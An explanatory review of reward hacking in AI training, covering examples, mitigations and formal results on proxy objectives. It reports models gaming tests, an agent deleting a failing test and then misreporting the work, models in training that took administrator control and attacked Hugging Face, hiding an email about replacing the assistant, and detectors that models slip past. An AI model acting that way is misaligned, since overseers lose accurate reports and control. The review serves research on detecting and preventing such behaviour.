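# Refining the specification, adversarial testing and outcome monitoring as responses to reward hacking

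## What is reward hacking, and what are the three responses to it?

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the measure its designers train it on without doing what they wanted. It arises because designers can seldom measure what they want directly, so they train on a stand-in. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives everyday examples of such stand-ins: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. Each usually rises and falls with what it represents, but not always.

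### How a score becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that behaviour from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely and behaviour from low-scoring attempts less likely. After many rounds the system has a settled set of tendencies, which researchers call its policy. The adjustment depends only on the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training fits the policy to the reward that engineers implemented, even if it differs from what they intended.

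Coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit code, are a simple case. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, makes training tasks for these agents. The team takes a change that developers of a public software project have already made, usually to fix a reported problem, and separates the fix from its tests. It returns the project to its state before the fix and gives the agent a description of the problem. When the agent has finished, a script runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail, which is the reward. Before using a task, the team checks that the script fails on the broken project and passes on the repaired one.

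| Term | Meaning | In the bug-fixing case |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down | A sound repair, worked out from the bug report and the code |
| Specification | Everything that tells the system what counts as success, including the means it may use | The bug report, the tests, the rules on network access |
| Proxy | A measurable stand-in for the intended goal | Passing the tests |
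| Grader | Whatever assigns the score | The script that runs the tests |
| Policy | What the system tends to do in each situation | The agent's habits, such as reading the code first or looking for a ready-made fix |
| Exploit | One particular way of getting a high score without meeting the intended goal | Copying the published fix out of the project's stored history |

The exploit in the last row is a problem even though the copied fix mends the bug, because the designers wanted an agent that can repair bugs nobody has solved yet. This bug was already fixed before training began. An agent that copies the fix gets the same pass as one that reasons, so training strengthens the copying.

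A training run can use a faulty proxy for some time before anything goes wrong. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a proxy misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. Reward hacking begins when training shifts the policy towards outputs that raise the proxy score but lower the true quality. Early in training, the proxy score and true quality tend to rise together, which is one reason designers trust the score.

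### Two early examples and a current one

The standard examples predate today's coding agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, draws on a collection of about 60 cases. In one, engineers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it was difficult, so the agent flipped it over instead, which put the bottom face on top.

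The other example comes from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly. To make learning easier, they added a smaller reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks again and again.

In both cases the learning algorithm worked as it should. Krakovna and colleagues trace the behaviour to a misspecified task, and they point out that someone testing only an algorithm's ability to find high scores would count the flipped block as a success. A surprising solution can be welcome when the specification is right. The same post mentions the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in its second game against Lee Sedol.

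Exploits had become more sophisticated by 2026. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor, a company that makes programming software, describes training a coding model. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite it. The reward is based on the tests for the deleted feature. The model found a cache left behind by a Python type-checking tool, worked out its file format, and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs). In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode into readable code to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

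Decoding an undocumented cache takes engineering skill, whereas flipping a block takes no knowledge of how points are assigned. The source of the fault also differed, because the Lego designers wrote a poor reward formula, while Cursor's tests may have been good and the weakness was a forgotten file. Krakovna and colleagues already used "task specification" broadly enough to cover a forgotten file, since they included the training environment (the task, files, tools and grader) as well as the reward.

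### Errors, bad graders and reward-seeking

A grader can fail correct work as well as pass incorrect work. *The Verification Horizon* describes tests that fail correct work. For example, if the expected output contains a typo, an agent that spells the word correctly loses the reward. This harms training by penalising good behaviour, but it is not reward hacking, because no agent has gained an undeserved score. It can still encourage reward hacking, because if honest work cannot pass a task, only an exploit can earn the reward.

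Graders also pass work that is wrong, often because the agent made a mistake while trying to solve the problem and the tests did not cover it. The Qwen Team uses "reward hacking" only when the agent actively exploits a weakness, such as by fetching the known answer from the internet.

That distinction is hard to apply in practice. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build large programs against tests the agents could see, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. One agent, asked for a compiler, produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which is an exploit by any definition. Other agents wrote features that worked alone but not together, which might be gaming or ordinary poor engineering. Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between the visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, so they use the term more broadly than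 the Qwen Team does.

In its 2025 guidance on cheating in AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST considers whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not whether the model understood that it was against the rules, because only the former affects whether the measurement is valid. This seems the better starting point for engineering too, because people can apply it without guessing at what went on inside the model. Some cases are still borderline. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports agents that wrongly assumed the answers to a programming contest were stored where they could read them, and wrote code to do so. METR counted the attempts as reward hacking because they looked like a habit from training, but conceded that "cheating" might be the wrong word.

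In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed every route to the answer and recorded how models still searched for one, first in the project's history, then in the version-control system's underlying storage, then across the whole file system. A hack rate, the share of attempts in which a system tries an exploit, therefore depends on who or what does the judging and whether failed tries count.

Reward hacking is different from reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The boat in Coast Runners hacked its reward but was not reward-seeking, because it had no notion of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking without hacking its reward. As long as it believes the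 grader rewards honest, excellent work, it may do such work and behave just like a model that cares about the task. Their behaviour differs only when the reward-seeking model believes the grader rewards something other than what the task requires. In one hand-picked example from the study, a user asked for an odd number, but a block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model satisfied the grader instead of the user.

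### What counts as a deployed learning system

Most language models are trained before release and do not change while people use them. They receive no reward during use, but habits from training can persist. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore uses "reward hacking" only for what happens in training and "specification gaming" for a trained model exploiting flaws in a task during deployment, though it allows that reward hacking may often cause specification gaming. The distinction is sometimes useful, but many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

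*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, describes a case in which a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent removed a failing test, then reported the tests as converted. It is unclear from the transcript whether training rewarded this behaviour, but a user who relied on the agent's summary would have believed the job was done.

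Other systems keep learning after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. At first the company discarded any example in which the model had made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. This exploit came from a data-cleaning rule, not from the tests or the reward formula, and the model learned it from work with real users.

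Some older systems are also examples of reward hacking. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) discuss recommender systems that social media companies train to maximise engagement, measured by time on the site or the chance of a click. Disinformation and extremist material appear to engage some users strongly, so these systems may learn to recommend them. Rudner and Toner also describe an Amazon tool for rating job applications. It learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with words like "women's". The tool did what its training objective called for, but that objective was a poor proxy for finding strong candidates.

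### The three responses

Rudner and Toner distinguish between what designers want (the ideal specification), what they build into the system (the design specification) and what the system does (the revealed specification). Reward hacking can occur when the design specification differs from the ideal one, and designers often discover the difference only from the system's behaviour. Three kinds of response address this problem, namely refining the specification, adversarial testing and outcome monitoring.

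Designers refine the specification by looking at what the system did, identifying what the written goal left out, rewriting it and training again. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest two additions: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. For a coding agent, the revision might add tests, clarify the bug report or rule out certain sources of help. The work goes in rounds because, as *The Verification Horizon* observes, people often cannot spell out their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission.

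Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for exploits, which are ways a system can get the score without achieving the goal. This is best done before training begins, so that the system has no chance to learn the exploits. The tester can be a person or another model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model from Xiaomi, describes a "hack agent" that probes coding environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses before training. The agent checks for exploits that engineers already know about and looks for new ones. The engineers can then harden the environment, which means changing it so that a known exploit no longer works.

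Outcome monitoring means checking whether the intended goal was achieved, and it needs a measure that plays no part in training the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that earns reward for providing network coverage and learns to hover near users while its battery drains dangerously. The coverage score looks fine, so engineers have to log battery use and service reliability separately to see the problem. With a chatbot, the real outcome is harder to measure. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood worsened, then examine whether the model did something wrong to cause it. The company uses sentiment to find conversations to examine and does not train the model to improve it. Training on sentiment would make it another proxy.

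The case for these responses is that they address the cause of reward hacking, which is the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. An instruction not to cheat, or a penalty for one known exploit, leaves that gap in place and may only make the behaviour less visible. However, in *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that no fixed reward stays effective as a model grows more capable. If so, the three responses cannot close the gap permanently, but they could still keep it small enough to manage. Their value would then depend on how long each improvement lasts and how much work it takes to maintain.

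## Why not simply forbid or punish the exploit?

Developers who discover an exploit often have easier options than rethinking the specification. They can tell the model not to use the exploit, penalize it when it does, remove bad examples from the training data or block the command it used. Researchers tested all of these in 2025 and 2026, and most lowered the hack rate. None closed the gap between the proxy and the intended goal, and several had side effects.

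### Telling the model not to cheat

Some exploits are so obvious that telling the model not to use them ought to be enough. One METR task asks a model to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, while keeping the resulting weights (the numbers that training produces) essentially the same. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model can copy the original weights and skip the training. METR reported hacking in almost every attempt at this task.

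In June 2025 METR also published hack rates for different prompts on one task, in a table that Rogero reproduces. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, and adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and also with a longer appeal explaining that Alzheimer's researchers would rely on the result. With a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended, it was 95%. None of these prompts came close to stopping the behaviour. Every figure is a multiple of five, so the samples may have been small and the differences between prompts could be chance.

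*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tests instructions more fairly, because it covers eight settings and a range of models released in 2025.

| Setting | What counts as gaming the specification |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Offering the rating link to friendly customers more often than to hostile ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
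| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Picking a wrong answer after learning that it will score well |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it carries a high reward |

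Every leading model gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of these settings. The researchers then added a prohibition that named the exact exploit, such as hard-coding test cases or sharing the rating link selectively. The rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less on the programming problems. The researchers expect weaker results in ordinary use, because developers seldom know every possible exploit and so cannot write prohibitions this specific.

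They also tried letting models give up. In three of the settings, no honest answer could satisfy the grader, so they offered a command for abandoning the programming problem or told the model to skip any data-entry task it could not solve. Invented answers in data entry fell below 3% for all models except Grok, which fell to 7%. The programming results were worse. Across the three settings, the option sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI and xAI models, while the other models' rates stayed level or rose slightly.

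Training is one reason instructions have limited effect. The same study compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms, with an average increase of 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Some of this may reflect greater skill, because the earlier versions sometimes could not get far enough into a task to exploit it. The researchers also could not tell whether training had rewarded actual exploits or only a style of reasoning that leads to them. Either way, an instruction added at the time of use has to counteract tendencies that training has already strengthened. Rogero notes that models sometimes break an instruction while referring to it in their written reasoning, so misunderstanding does not fully explain why instructions fail.

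### Taking away the reward

A penalty acts earlier, while the model is still learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment where they could measure a penalty's effect exactly. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses directly, is 1 only if the arithmetic solves the original puzzle. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward is a hack.

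In one puzzle, a model that could not reach the target of 57 changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another model rewrote the test so that it always returned "True".

The researchers first trained their models to imitate about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They had kept every example that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were hacks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but when it first imitated these examples, including the few hacks, it ended up hacking in 96% of attempts.

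They then tried four fixes on this model. The first was an instruction not to modify the test. The second was a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 off the reward for each hack. The third, inoculation prompting, was the opposite of a prohibition: the training prompt described the loophole and how to use it, and the researchers removed that text before testing. The fourth was to delete the hacked examples before training. All four brought the hack rate below 20%, but they had very different effects on honest work.

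| Fix | Share of puzzles solved honestly | What developers must have |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition in the training prompt | Settled near 40% with mild wording, fell to zero with strict wording | A description of the exploit |
| Penalty | Recovered and kept improving | A detector running throughout training |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered | A description of the exploit |
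| Filtering the examples | About 78%, the best result | A reliable correctness check, used once |

A hack rate alone would have made the strict prohibition look like a success, although the resulting model could no longer solve the puzzles.

The size of a penalty matters because a penalised hack can still earn more reward than an honest failure. With a penalty of 0.75, a hack in Countdown-Code earns 0.25 and a failed attempt earns nothing. A model that solves fewer than a quarter of its puzzles would earn more on average by hacking. The model in the Countdown-Code experiment could learn to solve most of its puzzles, which probably helped the penalties work.

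*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) tested penalties with less reliable detectors. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming puzzles. They told the model the name of the function that would run the tests, but not that it could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. The model discovered this after roughly 80 to 100 training steps. Without any countermeasure, it hacked in 79% of evaluation attempts, as judged against the full original tests.

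With a perfectly accurate detector, a penalty reduced hacking to about zero. Screening, which discards flagged attempts so that the model learns nothing from them, left a hacking rate of 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment with no loophole, which surprised the researchers.

Less accurate detectors gave worse results. When Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judge, it caught around 85% to 95% of the hacks but judged only half of all attempts correctly, because it flagged so much honest work. The penalty still gave some protection against hacking, but the model being trained learned less about programming. Screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs.

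One failed run shows why even a 90% accurate detector may not be enough. A passing solution earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty for a detected hack was 3 points. A caught hack therefore scored 0.5, while a missed one scored 3.5. If the detector catches nine in ten, the average hack scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points. An honest but wrong answer scored only 0.5. Since the training method strengthens whatever scores above the average for the same problem, and most honest answers were wrong, it favoured hacking. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average hack to −0.1, but honest solutions flagged by mistake would also have lost more.

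### When hacking comes back

A falling hack rate can also be temporary. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models programming problems and permission to edit the test function. In roughly the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but these attempts mostly failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new versions. The models then tried to solve the problems honestly for about 15 steps, but earned little reward because the problems were too hard for them. They went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

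Hacking declined here without any punishment, because it was not working, and it returned once the models found a version that worked. To test whether the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward, Wu and Tang switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never relapsed, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, and both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was tighter.

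They also tried a penalty based on a language-model judge, which had a general instruction to flag anything that seemed to exploit the evaluator. On test problems where the models could still edit the tests, this cut Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 99.9% to 31.6% and Llama's from 78.9% to 23.6%. A penalty based on a pattern in the models' internal activity that tracked shortcut-taking did better, but still left hack rates of 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama.

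### What the detector has to recognise

Hacks are easy to detect in Countdown-Code because every one changes a file that should stay the same, so comparing the files before and after will find it. Coding agents on real projects have many more ways to hack. *The Verification Horizon* lists several, including downloading a published fix, searching the web for the exact error message, changing the test settings and weakening the tests' expected results. Each leaves different evidence, so a detector needs a separate rule for each or a judge that can recognise them all.

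A penalty can directly discourage an exploit only if the detector flags it. Probably no one would have thought to list decoding the cache, as Cursor's model did, as an exploit beforehand. The Qwen Team therefore has to keep updating its behaviour monitor during training. Punishing whatever a monitor flags can also teach a model to conceal its behaviour.

### Blocking one route and finding another

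A model cannot use a blocked command at all, so blocking seems more secure than penalising, but many commands can lead to the same information. Rogero cites the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the Qwen Team blocked certain actions involving GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

The searches Gui recorded used many ordinary commands. Programmers use `git log`, `git diff` and `git show` every day. `git fsck` and `git reflog` can reveal deleted or disconnected versions, and `cat` or `find` can read the underlying files directly. Blocking the everyday commands would hinder legitimate debugging and still leave the files readable.

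In Countdown-Code, the 7B model almost always hacked by rewriting the test, whereas a 3B model hacked only by altering the puzzle in its own solution file. Locking the test file would have stopped the first exploit but not the second.

In a more serious case at OpenAI in 2026, according to Rogero, models in training spent more than two months exploiting an internal software-management system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses they had used and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The repairs dealt with the weaknesses OpenAI knew about but did not remove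 what earlier training had reinforced.

Closing loopholes before training can reduce hacking considerably. If developers add a block afterwards, the model may already have learned to look for a way around it.

### From hacking to other misconduct

Hacking can spread beyond the exploit that first earned the reward. Khalifa and colleagues trained models on the number puzzles, then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, a language-model monitor classified 3% as hacks before the puzzle training and 38% after it. The model had overridden the checker on the puzzles, but on HumanEval it wrote the answers to the visible tests into its code. It seems to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests, which a detector for edited files would not catch.

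The behaviour can spread well beyond programming. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to hack coding tasks also became more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Rogero notes that later training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave hints about how to cheat. The runs that learned to hack were hacking in nearly every attempt by the end. They then put the models in unrelated situations, including one where an AI trading assistant could expand its own role by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human colleague. Misconduct, as judged by another language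 model, rose at about the same time as hacking, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack.

Inoculation prompting largely prevented this spread. The model had been told that hacking was acceptable, and it still hacked during training, but its scores for other misconduct were close to those of models that had never hacked. A plausible explanation is that a model that hacks with permission is following instructions, so training does not strengthen disobedience or bad intent. Researchers do not fully understand the mechanism, and the results vary. Golechha and colleagues (2026), whom Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. In *Steering RL Training*, which looked at hacking itself, some inoculated models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others hacked almost all the time.

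Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended that view when challenged. After it learned to hack, though, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, so its stated opinion was a poor guide to what further training would do.

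Even where inoculation appears to work, the misconduct may only be dormant. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt telling it to do so. When they put the same prompt in front of unrelated questions, some of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise contrary to what the model's developers intended. The rate was 21.6% when the model had learned from another model's false answers and 11.6% when it had learned from its own, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

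In another experiment, examples led a model to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of responses. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in most runs. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and in some runs even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona.

Adding harmless training data had a similar weakness. When 20% of the examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in the form of code. A clean result on ordinary questions can therefore miss behaviour that appears when a prompt resembles the training data. These were small experiments using supervised fine-tuning, so they do not establish how often this happens after large-scale reinforcement learning.

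### The case for using them anyway

Dubiński and colleagues still think that inoculation and similar measures may be worth using, because they often remove misconduct in ordinary contexts and make it less common in others. The same is true of most of the simple fixes. A specific, one-sentence prohibition nearly eliminated invalid sales in one setting. Letting models skip impossible tasks stopped most of them from inventing data-entry answers. Deleting hacked examples prevented the problem in Countdown-Code and gave the best honest performance.

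Penalties can also reduce hacking beyond the exploit they target. As Khalifa and colleagues raised the penalty on their number puzzles, the hack rate measured by the monitor fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a harder set of programming problems, though the model had received no penalties on either set. Reluctance to exploit tests, like willingness, can apparently spread from one task to another. This is evidence against the view that punishment only moves the problem elsewhere, although it comes from one small model and closely related tasks.

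Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the training examples where developers can check them once in advance, and using penalties where they cannot. This is sensible advice for exploits that developers already know how to recognise. The fixes helped least where honest work had little chance of earning a reward, such as on a programming problem with a wrong test or puzzles beyond the model's ability. Changing the specification, by correcting the test or choosing problems the model can solve, would help more in those cases.

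## Why can no fixed objective be trusted under heavy optimisation?

Correcting a faulty test or choosing easier puzzles closes one gap between the proxy and the intended goal. Closing every gap in advance would require an objective that people could leave unchanged however hard a system optimised it. In several researchers' mathematical models, attempts to write such an objective nearly always fail. These models are greatly simplified, though, and some of the same work shows that a faulty objective can still be useful if people limit or revise it.

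### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They judge a policy by its value J, which is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value:

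J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no change that raises the proxy value can lower the true value.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms rather than choosing at random. Any increase in the proxy score is at least 1 point, and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most 1, so the owner's total can't fall. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

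The two-room reward also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose that each day it cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing. It then averages 1/3 of a point a day on the proxy and 1/2 in true value. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 on the proxy and 1 in true value. Switching from the kitchen routine to the random one raises the proxy and halves the true value.

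Skalse and colleagues prove that such a pair almost always exists. Their first theorem covers any environment with a finite number of states and actions. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is trivial, or if the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value. An equivalent proxy ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

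The proof is simplest for robots that can mix whole strategies, as in the cleaning example. It compares mixtures of the best and worst policies with any third policy. One mixture has the same true value as the third policy, and one has the same proxy value. If these mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the third policy on one measure and lower on the other. For the kitchen routine, one matching mixture cleans the whole house a third of the time and the other never does, so the halfway mixture cleans it one day in six. The full theorem needs a more technical argument, but it applies even if designers consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

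The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues found that any true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, and these points must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, every reward either ranks the policies in order along the line, ranks them in reverse or gives them all the same value, so no proxy can differ harmlessly from the true reward. Any two points lie on a line, so the guarantee needs at least three policies.

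Even with the correction, the theorem proves only that a safe proxy exists. Finding it may require knowledge that designers lack. Suppose the owner values the attic at 1 point, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. A proxy that rewards all three equally is then unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone. A designer who did not know whether the kitchen was worth 2 or 3 could not tell whether the proxy was safe.

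### An objective that leaves something out

Hackability means that a harmful change is possible, but training may never reach it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes conditions under which training will reach it. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The machine's objective includes only J of them, where J is less than L. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so they cannot all keep rising, and each has a minimum value.

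Their first theorem concerns a machine that raises the proxy to its highest feasible level and settles in a final state. If the proxy is continuous and increases with every attribute it includes, every attribute it omits ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher. The machine doesn't have to be hostile to the omitted attributes to do this, because they don't affect its score.

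Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a recommender system with four attributes:

- A, advertising revenue
- B, the quality of users' engagement
- C, the diversity of the content
- D, the well-being of the community

True utility is U = A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents as A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Because of the squares, each further point of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality can be measured, so the designers reward A + B.

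The table shows a worked example for one starting point with all floors at 0, assuming that the system uses the whole budget, raises A and B equally, and lowers C and D equally.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy, A + B | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

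The proxy works well at first, because revenue and engagement start low and raising them takes little away from the other two attributes. True utility peaks when all four attributes reach 5. Beyond that point, further gains in revenue and engagement are worth less than the losses they cause in the other two, but the proxy keeps rising, so a designer watching it alone would still see steady progress. Users become worse off than they were at the start only in the last 6% of the proxy's rise.

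### How large can the loss be?

The loss in this example is limited to 3.4 points because C and D cannot fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit.

One condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and reach that level is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns can produce this, if the benefit of raising an attribute keeps shrinking towards zero relative to the resources it uses. The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. Given the first condition, for any level of utility, however bad, a sufficiently low minimum guarantees that full optimisation will push true utility down to that level or below. This holds for every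 proxy that omits an attribute and every optimisation method.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* raises two objections. The first is that the theorem is too weak to explain ordinary failures, because real floors may be high enough to prevent a net loss. If the recommender had started with all four attributes at 3, for example, full optimisation would have raised true utility from 12 to 14.1. The second is that the compactness condition is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, and optimising a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

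Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is currently above its floor and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present. Combined with the first theorem, this condition implies that full optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The starting point in the table narrowly meets the condition, since the best possible utility with no content diversity is 17.3, compared with 17.6 at the start.

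This condition seems more useful in practice because designers can discuss it without a complete theory of value. They can ask whether any gain in revenue and engagement would make up for losing all diversity. If none would, they have a reason not to optimise the proxy indefinitely.

### What updating the objective requires

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person review the machine at regular intervals and either keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. Reviews alone don't guarantee a good outcome, since the machine could destroy a large amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue between reviews. If the machine might behave this badly, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

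They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers the omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the named ones. The person can then use each attribute's sensitivity, which is the gain in true utility from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. At each review, the person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. The new proxy is the true utility function with all other attributes fixed at their present levels.

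Within some region around the current state, any change that raises this proxy also raises true utility. If the machine cannot leave that region before the next review, every round is an improvement. The farthest it can travel is its maximum speed multiplied by the time between reviews, so a machine that works twice as fast needs reviews twice as often. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive.

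In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. At the start, this is 0.25 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is the right proxy. If the first review comes when A and B have reached 6, their sensitivity is 0.08 and that of C and D is 0.13, so the person should change the proxy to C + D. True utility then rises from 19.5 to 20 as all four attributes return to 5.

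At that point the sensitivities are equal and the person should switch the system off. The new proxy is as incomplete as the old one, and optimising it fully would drive A and B to 0 and true utility back down to 14.1. If C and D pass 6 before the next review, the update will have left users worse off than stopping at the first review.

The method requires the person to know which attributes matter, how sensitive utility is to each and how far the new proxy can be trusted. The machine must also allow the change. Neth objects that designers use proxies precisely because they cannot measure everything they care about, and someone who could calculate every sensitivity might not need a proxy.

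Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result for a machine that can also hold every omitted attribute constant. If the person repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state. For the recommender, the person could name A and C first, and the system would bring both to 5, raising utility from 17.6 to 18.8. Naming B and D next would raise utility to 20. Neither step could go too far, because the attributes outside the pair would not change. However, the machine would have to avoid affecting things its designers may be unable to list, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

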